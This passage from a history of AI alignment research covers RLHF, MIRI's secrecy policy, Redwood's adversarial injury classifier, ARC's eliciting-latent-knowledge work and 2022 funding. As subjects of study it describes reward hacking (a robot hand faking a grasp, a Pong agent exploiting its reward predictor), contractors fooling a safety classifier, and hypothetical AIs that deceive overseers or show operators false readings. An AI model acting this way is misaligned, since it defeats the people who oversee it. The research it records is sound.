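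| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens | The robot learns by trial and error, and some errors are disastrous |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | The new setting differs from the one it trained in |

Some of these problems are smaller versions of older worries. Yudkowsky's imagined AI that covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces and a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess both have badly chosen objectives. But a graduate student can build a simulated version of the robot and test whether a proposed remedy works.

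Simple remedies for the first problem quickly fail. The designers could penalize the robot for every change to its surroundings, but it would then try to stop people from changing anything. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not always harmless, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The measured change might also depend on how the robot's software describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or as always doing the same thing.

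Another remedy is to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings, so that it does not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to spill the water. Researchers already had a mathematical measure called "empowerment", roughly how precisely an agent can control what happens next, but it does not measure how large the consequences are. A robot that can only press or not press a single button scores very low, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes. A penalty on empowerment might even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

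"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately avoided discussing superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and that the same basic problems would become more important as AI systems became more capable and independent. This made the subject acceptable to researchers who did not share MIRI's views about the future. MIRI had hoped its mathematical work would do the same. Experimenters can learn from a robot that breaks a vase because they can switch it off and try again. The weakness of this approach is that such experiments reveal much less about a system that can prevent them from switching it off.

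MIRI objected that the most advanced systems, if built on the same principles as current ones, would be too opaque to align, however much safety researchers improved current systems. Another criticism is that the five problems describe a designer and a machine, while a real accident may also involve managers, customers and bystanders. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and looks for difficulties that such a framework does not adequately address.

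### Training a robot to do a backflip

A year later, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the experiment that did most to establish reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of which outputs are better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from the fact that people can often recognize good behavior, such as scrambling an egg well, without being able to define it. Scoring everything a learning program does would take far too much of a person's time, because these programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead trained a second neural network to predict the person's judgments.

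The method repeats four steps:

1. A program, such as the controller of a simulated robot, acts in its environment. It behaves randomly at first.
2. The system selects two clips of this behavior, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot compare them.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor adjusts its weights to agree better with all the choices collected so far.
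4. The program learns by reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as possible, which produces new behavior to compare.

The reward predictor gives every moment of a clip a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

**P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))**

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula gives the person about a 73% chance of choosing the first, and a lead of 3 raises this to 95%. The gap between two chess players' ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning in a similar way. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even an obvious comparison can produce a careless answer. This lowers the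 73% to about 71% and caps the prediction at 95%.

The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Teaching it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, although DeepMind (2017) mentioned it as something that feedback from a non-expert could teach.

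Hired contractors gave most of the feedback in the other tests, in which the program had to do a standard task without seeing its score. With 700 comparisons, the method almost matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. It was less consistent on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded the program for getting closer to other cars before it had learned to pass them. In Qbert it never got past the first level, possibly because clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge.

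Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could be seen as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a theory that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley had published the year before. In this special case, the person may only state preferences. Their method was more practical than the Berkeley theorems because it worked on tasks that nobody had simplified for the purpose, with ordinary people who made mistakes.

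### What human feedback did not solve

A program that maximizes predicted reward will exploit the predictor's errors. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one program learned to play Pong without losing points but never learned to score. It sometimes kept up the same rally forever. Comparing new clips throughout training largely prevented such behavior, since people could correct the predictor as the program changed.

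New comparisons do not help if the person making them is wrong. OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers noticed the trick, so they could fix the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. The method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, so it offers no protection against bad work that looks good to everyone.

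Ought took up this problem, called scalable oversight, in 2018. At OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different answer, called debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The company's safety researchers also began applying RLHF to text instead of robots, where such problems were likely to matter more. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how a language model wrote several summaries of a text, people compared them, and the model learned from a system trained to predict their choices. To get more reliable judgments, OpenAI hired a few contractors to compare the summaries instead of using an online marketplace for casual work.

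### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI also wanted to hire engineers, but for research that had little in common with the companies' work. It could afford to partly because several people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency donated in 2017. That year it began exploring new lines of research alongside agent foundations, as it announced in its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). Its recruits included Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell programmer, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

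Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. MIRI's *2018 Update* said its researchers were looking for an entirely different foundation, as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent by design. They tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, so even MIRI was moving somewhat toward experiments. But MIRI did not expect the programs to do anything useful soon, and the update gave no technical details.

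Nate Soares, the executive director, called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. As a child he was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out concepts that any student can now learn. Soares thought that people were still confused in this way about words such as "optimization", and that nobody could aim a very powerful AI at a goal until someone had made those words precise.

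MIRI had also decided that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default." Results would stay inside the institute unless it made a specific decision to release them. It gave several reasons:

- Writing for outsiders took time, and MIRI thought there was little time left. Half-formed ideas would not help other people much anyway.
- A better understanding of alignment might help companies build more powerful AI. Soares compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors and does not make computers any faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory eventually helped people invent modern machine learning. It is hard to know in advance which of the two a new idea will resemble.
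- Researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room.

Soares admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get scientific feedback, help people elsewhere and persuade donors. He expected these difficulties to be substantial but thought the research would still go faster overall. Losing feedback was probably the most serious, since Open Philanthropy had relied on outside reviews to judge MIRI's work, and outsiders could not review research they had not seen. Soares also said that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which came from the Löbian obstacle, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

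In 2018 Soares wrote of the new research that "none of us expect this research to die soon." Just over two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. It had progressed too slowly for the time they thought was left. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the problem was very hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders were even less able to find out, which made it hard for them to avoid the same mistakes.

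The project failed for reasons other than funding. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Despite MIRI's secrecy, its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, gave it $4.38 million that year, more than two-thirds of its reported donations. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

MIRI continued its public research in agent foundations. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Another MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger, compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them intended for machine learning systems. But the institute's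 leaders remained pessimistic about nearly all the approaches popular elsewhere, and they had no new plan of their own.

### Influence or cover?

By 2020 some people thought that safety researchers were making companies such as OpenAI more dangerous. The forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* links to a thread from that August about whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk. Critics mainly argued that safety researchers lent talent to companies racing to build more powerful AI, and that their presence made those companies look responsible.

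Christiano took seriously the possibility that his alignment research could make the world worse. When someone asked him how, his answers included giving "social cover" to irresponsible projects that only pretended to work on alignment, which would make them harder for the world to block. He also said developers might need alignment techniques to make powerful AI useful at all, in which case his work would bring the danger closer. He thought both outcomes were less likely than his work making no difference. Thousands of people were trying to make AI more capable, so he could add very little to their efforts, but he was a much larger part of the small group working on alignment.

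A reader replied that this calculation might be too comforting. If safety researchers are right about important things that the rest of the field has missed, they may speed up AI far more than their small number suggests. RLHF gives this objection some support, because it makes models more useful to customers as well as easier to control, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. But researchers had been studying how machines could learn from human ratings for years before 2017, and a company with a capable but unhelpful language model would have had good reason to try the method. The safety researchers probably made RLHF arrive sooner, but someone else would very likely have developed it without them.

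The case for working inside a company is strongest for developing safety methods. OpenAI's safety researchers tested RLHF on the company's own models, and no independent organization of the time had a comparable chance to see its ideas adopted. The case is weaker for influencing what to build, how fast to build it and when to sell it, because safety teams can advise on these decisions but executives and investors make them.

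### The departures from OpenAI

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, whose development Amodei had led, and soon afterward launched its first commercial product, a service that sold other companies access to its models. On December 29, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Sam Altman said he looked forward to working with them, and Amodei told the staff that everyone shared the goal of safe AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI also said safety was a priority for the whole company, and put Mira Murati in charge of bringing research, products and safety closer together.

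Neither side mentioned a quarrel, as is usual in such announcements. Amodei later said he left because he no longer trusted the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*. By then he ran a competitor, Anthropic, and had an obvious interest in that account. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei had also thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety, and that Anthropic was now struggling with commercial pressure. If Amodei's account is accurate, it weakens the case that safety researchers could influence a company from inside, since as vice president of research he had far more authority than most of them could expect.

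Christiano, by contrast, left OpenAI in January 2021 mainly to return to theory. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the alignment team. He said it was not a complete coincidence that he left when others did. Many of the people he talked to most had gone, so he had less to gain by staying. He still thought OpenAI was a good place to do applied alignment research. Leike, who arrived from DeepMind at about the same time, took over his team.

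## The first organizations built around language models, 2020–2021

OpenAI's GPT-3 changed what people outside the AI companies could study. Earlier alignment researchers had mostly written about machines that nobody could build, or experimented on programs that did one thing, such as playing a video game. GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of tasks, and a user could set it a new one by typing a few examples in ordinary English. It made absurd mistakes and did not pursue goals, so it was a long way from the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky had worried about. But it could write about almost anything, including violence and deceit, and a researcher could observe its failures from a laptop.

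The cheapest way to work with GPT-3 was to prompt it, or give it text to continue, through OpenAI's paid service. Users could not see the model's weights, and OpenAI could cut off their access. Researchers who wanted more control could take a smaller model whose weights were public and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. They could also try to rebuild GPT-3, since OpenAI had described how it worked, though a nonprofit could afford only a much smaller copy.

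### Four foundings

Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. In March 2021 the group released GPT-Neo, whose largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. EleutherAI is a borderline case for this history because it cared at least as much about open access to language models as about alignment. But independent safety researchers could retrain its models and study their internals, which they could not do with GPT-3, and EleutherAI later ran alignment projects.

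*Timeline of AI safety* lists three more organizations for 2021, including Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Anthropic, a company, came from the same circle as the new nonprofits and competed with them for recruits. Paul Christiano founded ARC to work on theory.

The third was Redwood Research, which seems to have existed in some form since 2019. Buck Shlegeris, its chief technology officer, had previously worked at MIRI. He told his colleague Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Redwood grew out of another project, which he and several others dropped in mid-2021 to do experimental alignment research. By October it had ten staff in Berkeley. Nate Thomas was chief executive for two years, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, and shared the board with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had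 given Redwood more than $9.4 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's money, had given nearly $1.3 million, according to the wiki article *Redwood Research*.

In a public Q&A in October 2021, Redwood Research estimated that about 100 people were doing alignment research because they feared a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Roughly 30 worked in alignment organizations, 30 in companies, 30 in universities and 10 independently. Redwood imagined a field of 1,000 people, with half in organizations like its own, because it thought a group devoted to alignment could more easily stay focused on the central problems.

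Redwood did not plan to build advanced AI, so its research would matter only if companies adopted it. Shlegeris assumed that a company would use a safety technique if the pressure to do so outweighed the inconvenience. Redwood could reduce the inconvenience by working out the practical details in advance. It could do much less about the pressure, which would have to come from employees, customers, investors or regulators.

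### Training a filter to catch every injury

Christiano proposed Redwood's first large project. He thought alignment had two main difficulties. The first was that people might be unable to tell that an AI's action was bad, and so reward it. The second was that even if people could recognize bad actions, the AI might behave well during training and then do something catastrophic in a rare situation that training had not covered. Christiano spent nearly all his own time on the first difficulty, and Redwood took on the second.

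Redwood's method was adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. It practiced on a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the system had to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury. Contractors without special training could recognize most injuries, even though nobody could define an injury with a formula.

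The system had two parts. A GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on fan fiction generated sentences, and a classifier with only 304 million weights scored each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a chosen threshold and generated another.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe how they built the classifier:

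1. Contractors labeled 166,210 snippets, each consisting of a story excerpt and a proposed next sentence. About 10% contained an injury. The researchers counted "unsure" as an injury, to make the classifier cautious.
2. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would score below 0.05.
3. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples many times over, and the researchers kept paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
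4. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

The researchers retrained the classifier after each search. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, had been an engineer on OpenAI's alignment team, according to AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). His new team of outsiders could now prompt a large model, fine-tune a partial copy of it, and train a filter on top.

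Adversarial training about doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure in the classifier. The average rose from 20 minutes for the original classifier to 44 for the final one when they worked without the tool, and from 13 to 26 when they used it. Most of the failures they found in the final classifier also existed in earlier versions, so the training had not simply replaced old weaknesses with new ones.

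The researchers then tested each version on about 100,000 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. They also asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. If people preferred the filtered sentences 50% of the time, that would mean filtering did not affect quality.

| Version of the classifier | Adversarial snippets added | Injuries missed out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Preference for filtered sentences |
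|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With handwritten examples | 1,492 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases | 12,514 more | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 more | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The classifier rejected a quarter of harmless snippets, but this hardly reduced the quality of the stories. The researchers could therefore use a threshold of about 0.002, which blocked anything remotely suspicious. Such a strict threshold probably would not work for a task in which many of the cautious refusals had serious drawbacks.

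On ordinary snippets, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries, a result compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. To show by random testing that the classifier missed fewer than one injury in a million, Redwood would have had to test it on about three million injuries without a miss. Only 2.4% of ordinary snippets contained an injury, so contractors would have had to label more than 120 million snippets.

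### The optimistic report and the correction

On May 5, 2022, Redwood Research announced that adversarial training had made the classifier more robust against all three kinds of attack. It described the result as progress toward techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave.

Four months later, Redwood Research withdrew that assessment. Its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* admits that the tone of the announcement was "too positive." Redwood had aimed to build a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, Thomas wrote a sentence that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly." The final classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury and would have let it through.

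Redwood gave several explanations. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark hinting that someone had cut a throat the day before. The classifier never trained on the worst failures. Redwood had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat the same few tricks. The classifier may have learned only to recognize those tricks, in which case much of the apparent gain would not carry over to other injuries.

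The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would have accepted more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites, most of which contained injuries. A larger model would have done better, but Redwood thought that using one would have taught the organization little about alignment, because the classifier failed by misunderstanding stories. The disasters Redwood feared would require an AI to understand a situation very well, for example to break into its own data center and show the operators false readings.

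Shlegeris later said that Redwood had felt pressure to look strong and competent, partly because it was competing with Anthropic for staff. Several people had complained about the first report, and he found Karnofsky's criticism the most helpful. He also wished that Redwood had begun with a one-month project, expecting its first attempt to be poor. Anthropic later used similar ideas in filters that stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers, but its researcher Ethan Perez told Shlegeris that Redwood's paper hadn't influenced them much.

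The correction made the experiment more useful to other researchers, who now knew which parts of the design had failed. Redwood pointed out that a better-run project might have done much better, so the experiment was not evidence that adversarial training cannot work.

### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood, arguing that it had produced too little for the money it received. They calculated that it had received just over $21 million, a third of it for a shared office, and had employed 6 to 15 researchers at a time. They estimated that its funding was 3.5 times that of Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, but acknowledged that Redwood compared better when they counted only people working on alignment.

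The critics blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers. They called the classifier's failure "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers against much simpler attacks. On a standard test, the best defense still got fewer than half the images right after an attacker made barely visible changes. They thought Redwood should have read more of this work and brought a new idea to the problem.

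They also objected to how Redwood treated its staff and to its closeness to its main funder. About ten people had left, some after sudden dismissals, and one trial period had lasted four months. Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board while helping to run Open Philanthropy, and some of Redwood's leaders had personal relationships with its grantmakers.

Thomas replied that Redwood's most important mistake was growing too quickly, which Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about more than once. He denied that the team had been ignorant of the field, saying it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting.

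Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, argued that people can call any ambitious project obviously doomed once it has failed. He had heard similar warnings about some of his own most successful research. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but was too slow to see that its approach was not working. After the paper, Redwood spent several more months on simpler versions before giving up, and part of that delay came from unfamiliarity with earlier research.

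Steinhardt's reply defends the choice of problem well, and the critics agreed that the choice had not been their main concern. The reply does not address the complaints about management, several of which Thomas accepted. The conflict of interest is harder to judge. Funders often take board seats, and Karnofsky criticized the first report despite his. But outsiders could not tell whether Open Philanthropy would have given $10 million to an organization with almost no record if its founders had been strangers. Redwood later worked on interpretability, then on methods for using AI safely even when it may be misaligned, and its main funder continued to support it.

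### The diamond in the vault

ARC first worked on how to judge an AI that knows things its overseers do not, the problem Redwood had set aside. It published its first technical report, on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), in December 2021. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as training models to answer honestly when a question has a clear answer and the model knows it.

The report's example is an AI called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. It controls the vault's machinery, and its owner watches through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any series of actions. The owner chooses the series of actions whose predicted video looks best.

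Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still show the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the theft and the picture, but this information is hard to find among its internal numbers. The owner could add cameras that watch one another. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls this sensible but insufficient, because a sophisticated enough AI might find a plan that fools them all, and it would be dangerous to rely on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI itself.

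ARC's starting proposal was a second network, the "reporter", that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The owner trains it on cases in which people know the answer. Two very different reporters would get every one of these cases right:

- The **direct translator** finds out what the predictor knows and says it in English.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that.

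The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the video is misleading. The translator would answer that the diamond is gone, and the simulator that it is still there. But the owner cannot train on such cases without already knowing which videos are misleading, so training gives no reason to expect one reporter over the other. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same point to chatbots. A model that calculates what people are most likely to believe will also answer "yes" when someone asks if it is being completely honest.

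ARC treated the problem as a two-player game. One player proposed a way to train the reporter, and the other tried to describe a situation in which that training would produce a human simulator. A single plausible failure was enough to defeat the proposal. For example, one player might suggest rewarding the simplest reporter. The other could answer that the predictor may represent the world so differently from humans that translating its knowledge is more complicated than imitating a person.

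In early 2022 ARC invited the public to propose solutions and offered prizes. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 to 56 of them, mostly as prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and honorable mentions of $1,000. None solved the problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one attempt in which the owner rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while a direct translator's answer changes with what really happened.

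A dishonest reporter can pass this test too. Suppose people who see a certain video should be 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter can use the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness and answer "yes" nine times out of ten. Its answers vary as the predictor's state changes, and each is consistent with the video, but they don't depend on whether this particular diamond is safe.

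The prize showed that many intelligent people could not find an easy solution that ARC had missed. It was not evidence that real models behave like human simulators, and ARC acknowledged that the failures it described might never occur in practice. Still, the example shows why a model's good record on questions people can check is weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't.

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also introduces a project to study the problem in real neural networks. It notes that researchers usually try to find out what a model believes by asking it in some way, which is the method ARC used its example to warn against.

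### Heuristic arguments

The failed proposals led ARC to think that rewarding the right answers was not enough and that it also needed to understand how a network arrived at them. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but nobody can prove much of interest about a network with billions of weights. In November 2022 Christiano and his ARC colleagues Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a weaker substitute called a heuristic argument, which supports an estimate that later arguments can overturn.

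Prime numbers provide a simple example. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. How often are two numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, both prime? A heuristic argument starts by assuming that the two events are unrelated, and then corrects the estimate whenever someone points out a connection:

1. If the events are unrelated, the probabilities multiply, and both numbers are prime about 1 time in 190.
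2. A large prime is odd, so the number two above it is odd as well. Odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 95.
3. A large prime is not a multiple of three. This raises the chance that the number two above it is a multiple of three from one third to one half, and the estimate falls to about 1 in 127.
4. Similar corrections for five, seven and so on bring it to about 1 in 145.

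Each of these steps is a reason to change the estimate, though none proves that such pairs occur at that rate. ARC wanted to do something similar for neural networks by finding which parts of a network are connected and treating everything else as unrelated. It hoped to turn this into a general procedure a computer could carry out, since there are too many connections for a person to work through.

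In the vault, the predictor normally predicts a video of the diamond because the diamond is there. Suppose researchers had a heuristic argument that captured this explanation. If the predictor then predicted the same video for a plan that the explanation did not cover, something else would have to be causing the prediction. The owner could reject the plan without knowing about the thief or having a reporter.

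A heuristic argument might also estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to appear in testing, the problem Redwood had run into with its two missed injuries. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small language models would produce very unlikely words. Some of their methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity. Others searched for inputs that made the word more likely, then corrected for having sampled those inputs more often than they would normally occur. Both kinds did better than random sampling. On these small models, the search methods, which were a more systematic version of what Redwood's contractors had done, did better than the extrapolation methods, which were closer to ARC's theory.

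ARC has not turned heuristic arguments into a working safety method for large models. By late 2025 it was pursuing the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on many inputs with the same amount of computation. It still worked with small or idealized networks. Christiano had left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and ARC's team for testing dangerous abilities had become a separate organization, METR. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that around the end of 2021 people at Redwood thought ARC might find a good solution to the main alignment problems within months, but that this hope "did not pan out."

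### Two standards of progress

Redwood and ARC both made progress by looking for failures. Redwood searched for inputs that one existing classifier got wrong, and could measure how many minutes each search took. ARC looked for failures in any network that a training method might conceivably produce. Redwood would have considered a tenfold drop in missed injuries a major success, but ARC would have counted it only if it came from a method for which nobody could describe a failure.

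ARC's standard protects against the mistake in Redwood's first report. A classifier that has only learned to recognize the contractors' tricks is an obvious counterexample, and researchers could have described it before spending months on labels. But the standard gives researchers little idea of how close they are to a solution, because a proposal that works for almost every network fails the standard just as a bad one does. It can also lead them to reject a method because of a network that no real training process would produce.

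An advantage of Redwood's experiments was that they could quickly prove the team wrong. Thomas needed 40 minutes to find a sentence that contradicted the optimistic account, and anyone could see that it described an injury. Researchers developing a theory about future systems may work for years before they find out whether it applies to anything.

In 2021 Redwood said it would be fairly surprised if anyone found alignment techniques it could trust without more theoretical progress, and it planned to rely on groups such as ARC for that progress. GPT-3 had made new experiments possible, but Christiano responded to this period by founding ARC to work on theory as well as helping to direct Redwood's experimental organization. These foundings therefore fit poorly with a simple shift in alignment research from mathematics to experiments.

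## The money of 2022, the organizations it started and its sudden loss

Redwood and ARC had started with help from a small circle of established donors. In late February 2022 those donors were joined by the FTX Future Fund, which gave money much faster. Most of the fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some from three of his colleagues. According to its launch announcement, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Its whole team resigned less than nine months after the launch.

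### How the Future Fund gave money away

Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement. The fund's interests included safe AI, pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers. The fund particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It asked anyone starting an organization to send a one-minute video.

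The fund treated its first year as a test of different ways to give money away. It held a three-week open call in which anyone could apply. In regranting, it gave other people budgets and let them choose the recipients. The staff also picked some projects. In its midyear report, the FTX Future Fund (2022) gave rounded totals for each method. The table shows these totals with the report's figures for AI. The AI figure for staff choices is the AI total minus the amounts for the other two methods.

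| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Of which for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff choices | 25 | $73 million | 1, worth about $4 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76, worth $20 million |

AI received only 15% of the money, and regrantors chose most of the AI projects. The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced the regranting program with 21 people, whose budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April there were more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. It paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how well they chose.

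A regrantor sent each proposal to the fund's staff, who mainly checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community. They usually approved it within 72 hours. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to pay him to work on the subject full time. The fund approved the grant within a day, before the student had to answer a law firm. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants, took a median of 29 days to answer applicants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to its payout report.

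The fund thought it would have made about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without giving the regrantors special trust. If so, regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects the staff had not heard of. But the fund was judging its own decisions after only a few months, and more than half the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The open call disappointed the fund because more than 1,700 applications produced few founders from outside effective altruism and took a lot of staff time to read.

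The $20 million for AI was a large sum in a small field. In four months, the Future Fund gave nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given to AI safety in its first four years, about $23 million. At that pace, the Future Fund would have given more than $60 million in a full year, whereas Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

Much of the money went to people and groups already at work. Ought received $5 million for Elicit, nearly half of everything regrantors gave to AI. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for alignment theory, and AI Impacts received up to $250,000 to repeat its survey of machine learning researchers. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer study, mostly in AI safety. FTX's largest investment connected with AI safety was the $500 million it put into Anthropic,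 25 times as much as the Future Fund had given to AI by midyear.

### The organizations of 2022

Future Fund money was important to two of the year's new organizations. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher from Berkeley, and Oliver Zhang started the **Center for AI Safety** in San Francisco. They wanted to draw ordinary machine learning researchers into safety work through courses, prizes, competitions and free computing power. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later counted $6.5 million in payments to the center between May and September 2022.

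Esben Kran started **Apart Research** in Denmark with a $95,000 regrant. Apart ran research competitions, usually over a weekend, and helped promising teams develop their results into papers. It is the clearest case of an organization created through regranting, and its first grant was small enough that several other donors could have made it.

Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of EleutherAI's founders, started **Conjecture**, a London company, with Gabriel Alfour to study how language models work and how people might control them. Unlike the other two organizations, it raised money from technology investors instead of applying for grants, but one of those investors was Bankman-Fried.

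The other new organizations did not owe their start to the Future Fund, as far as their known funding shows:

- Adam Gleave, who was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Karl Berzins founded **FAR**, first called the Fund for Alignment Research. It initially hired engineers to help safety researchers elsewhere, then built its own research team. Longterm Wiki dates a $625,000 grant to FAR for general support from Open Philanthropy to December 2022, after the Future Fund's collapse.
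- Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Rebecca Gorman started **Aligned AI** as a company. They studied how an AI should extend a goal it learned in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones, and hoped to sell the resulting methods.
- Andrew Critch and Nick Hay founded **Encultured AI** to make a video game in which researchers could test how AI systems treat people and one another. The company later turned to medical AI.
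- Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues launched **Epoch**, now Epoch AI, with about $2 million from Open Philanthropy. It measures trends in the computing power, data and algorithms behind AI. This makes it a borderline case, since its results are useful for planning safety research but do not themselves make AI safer.

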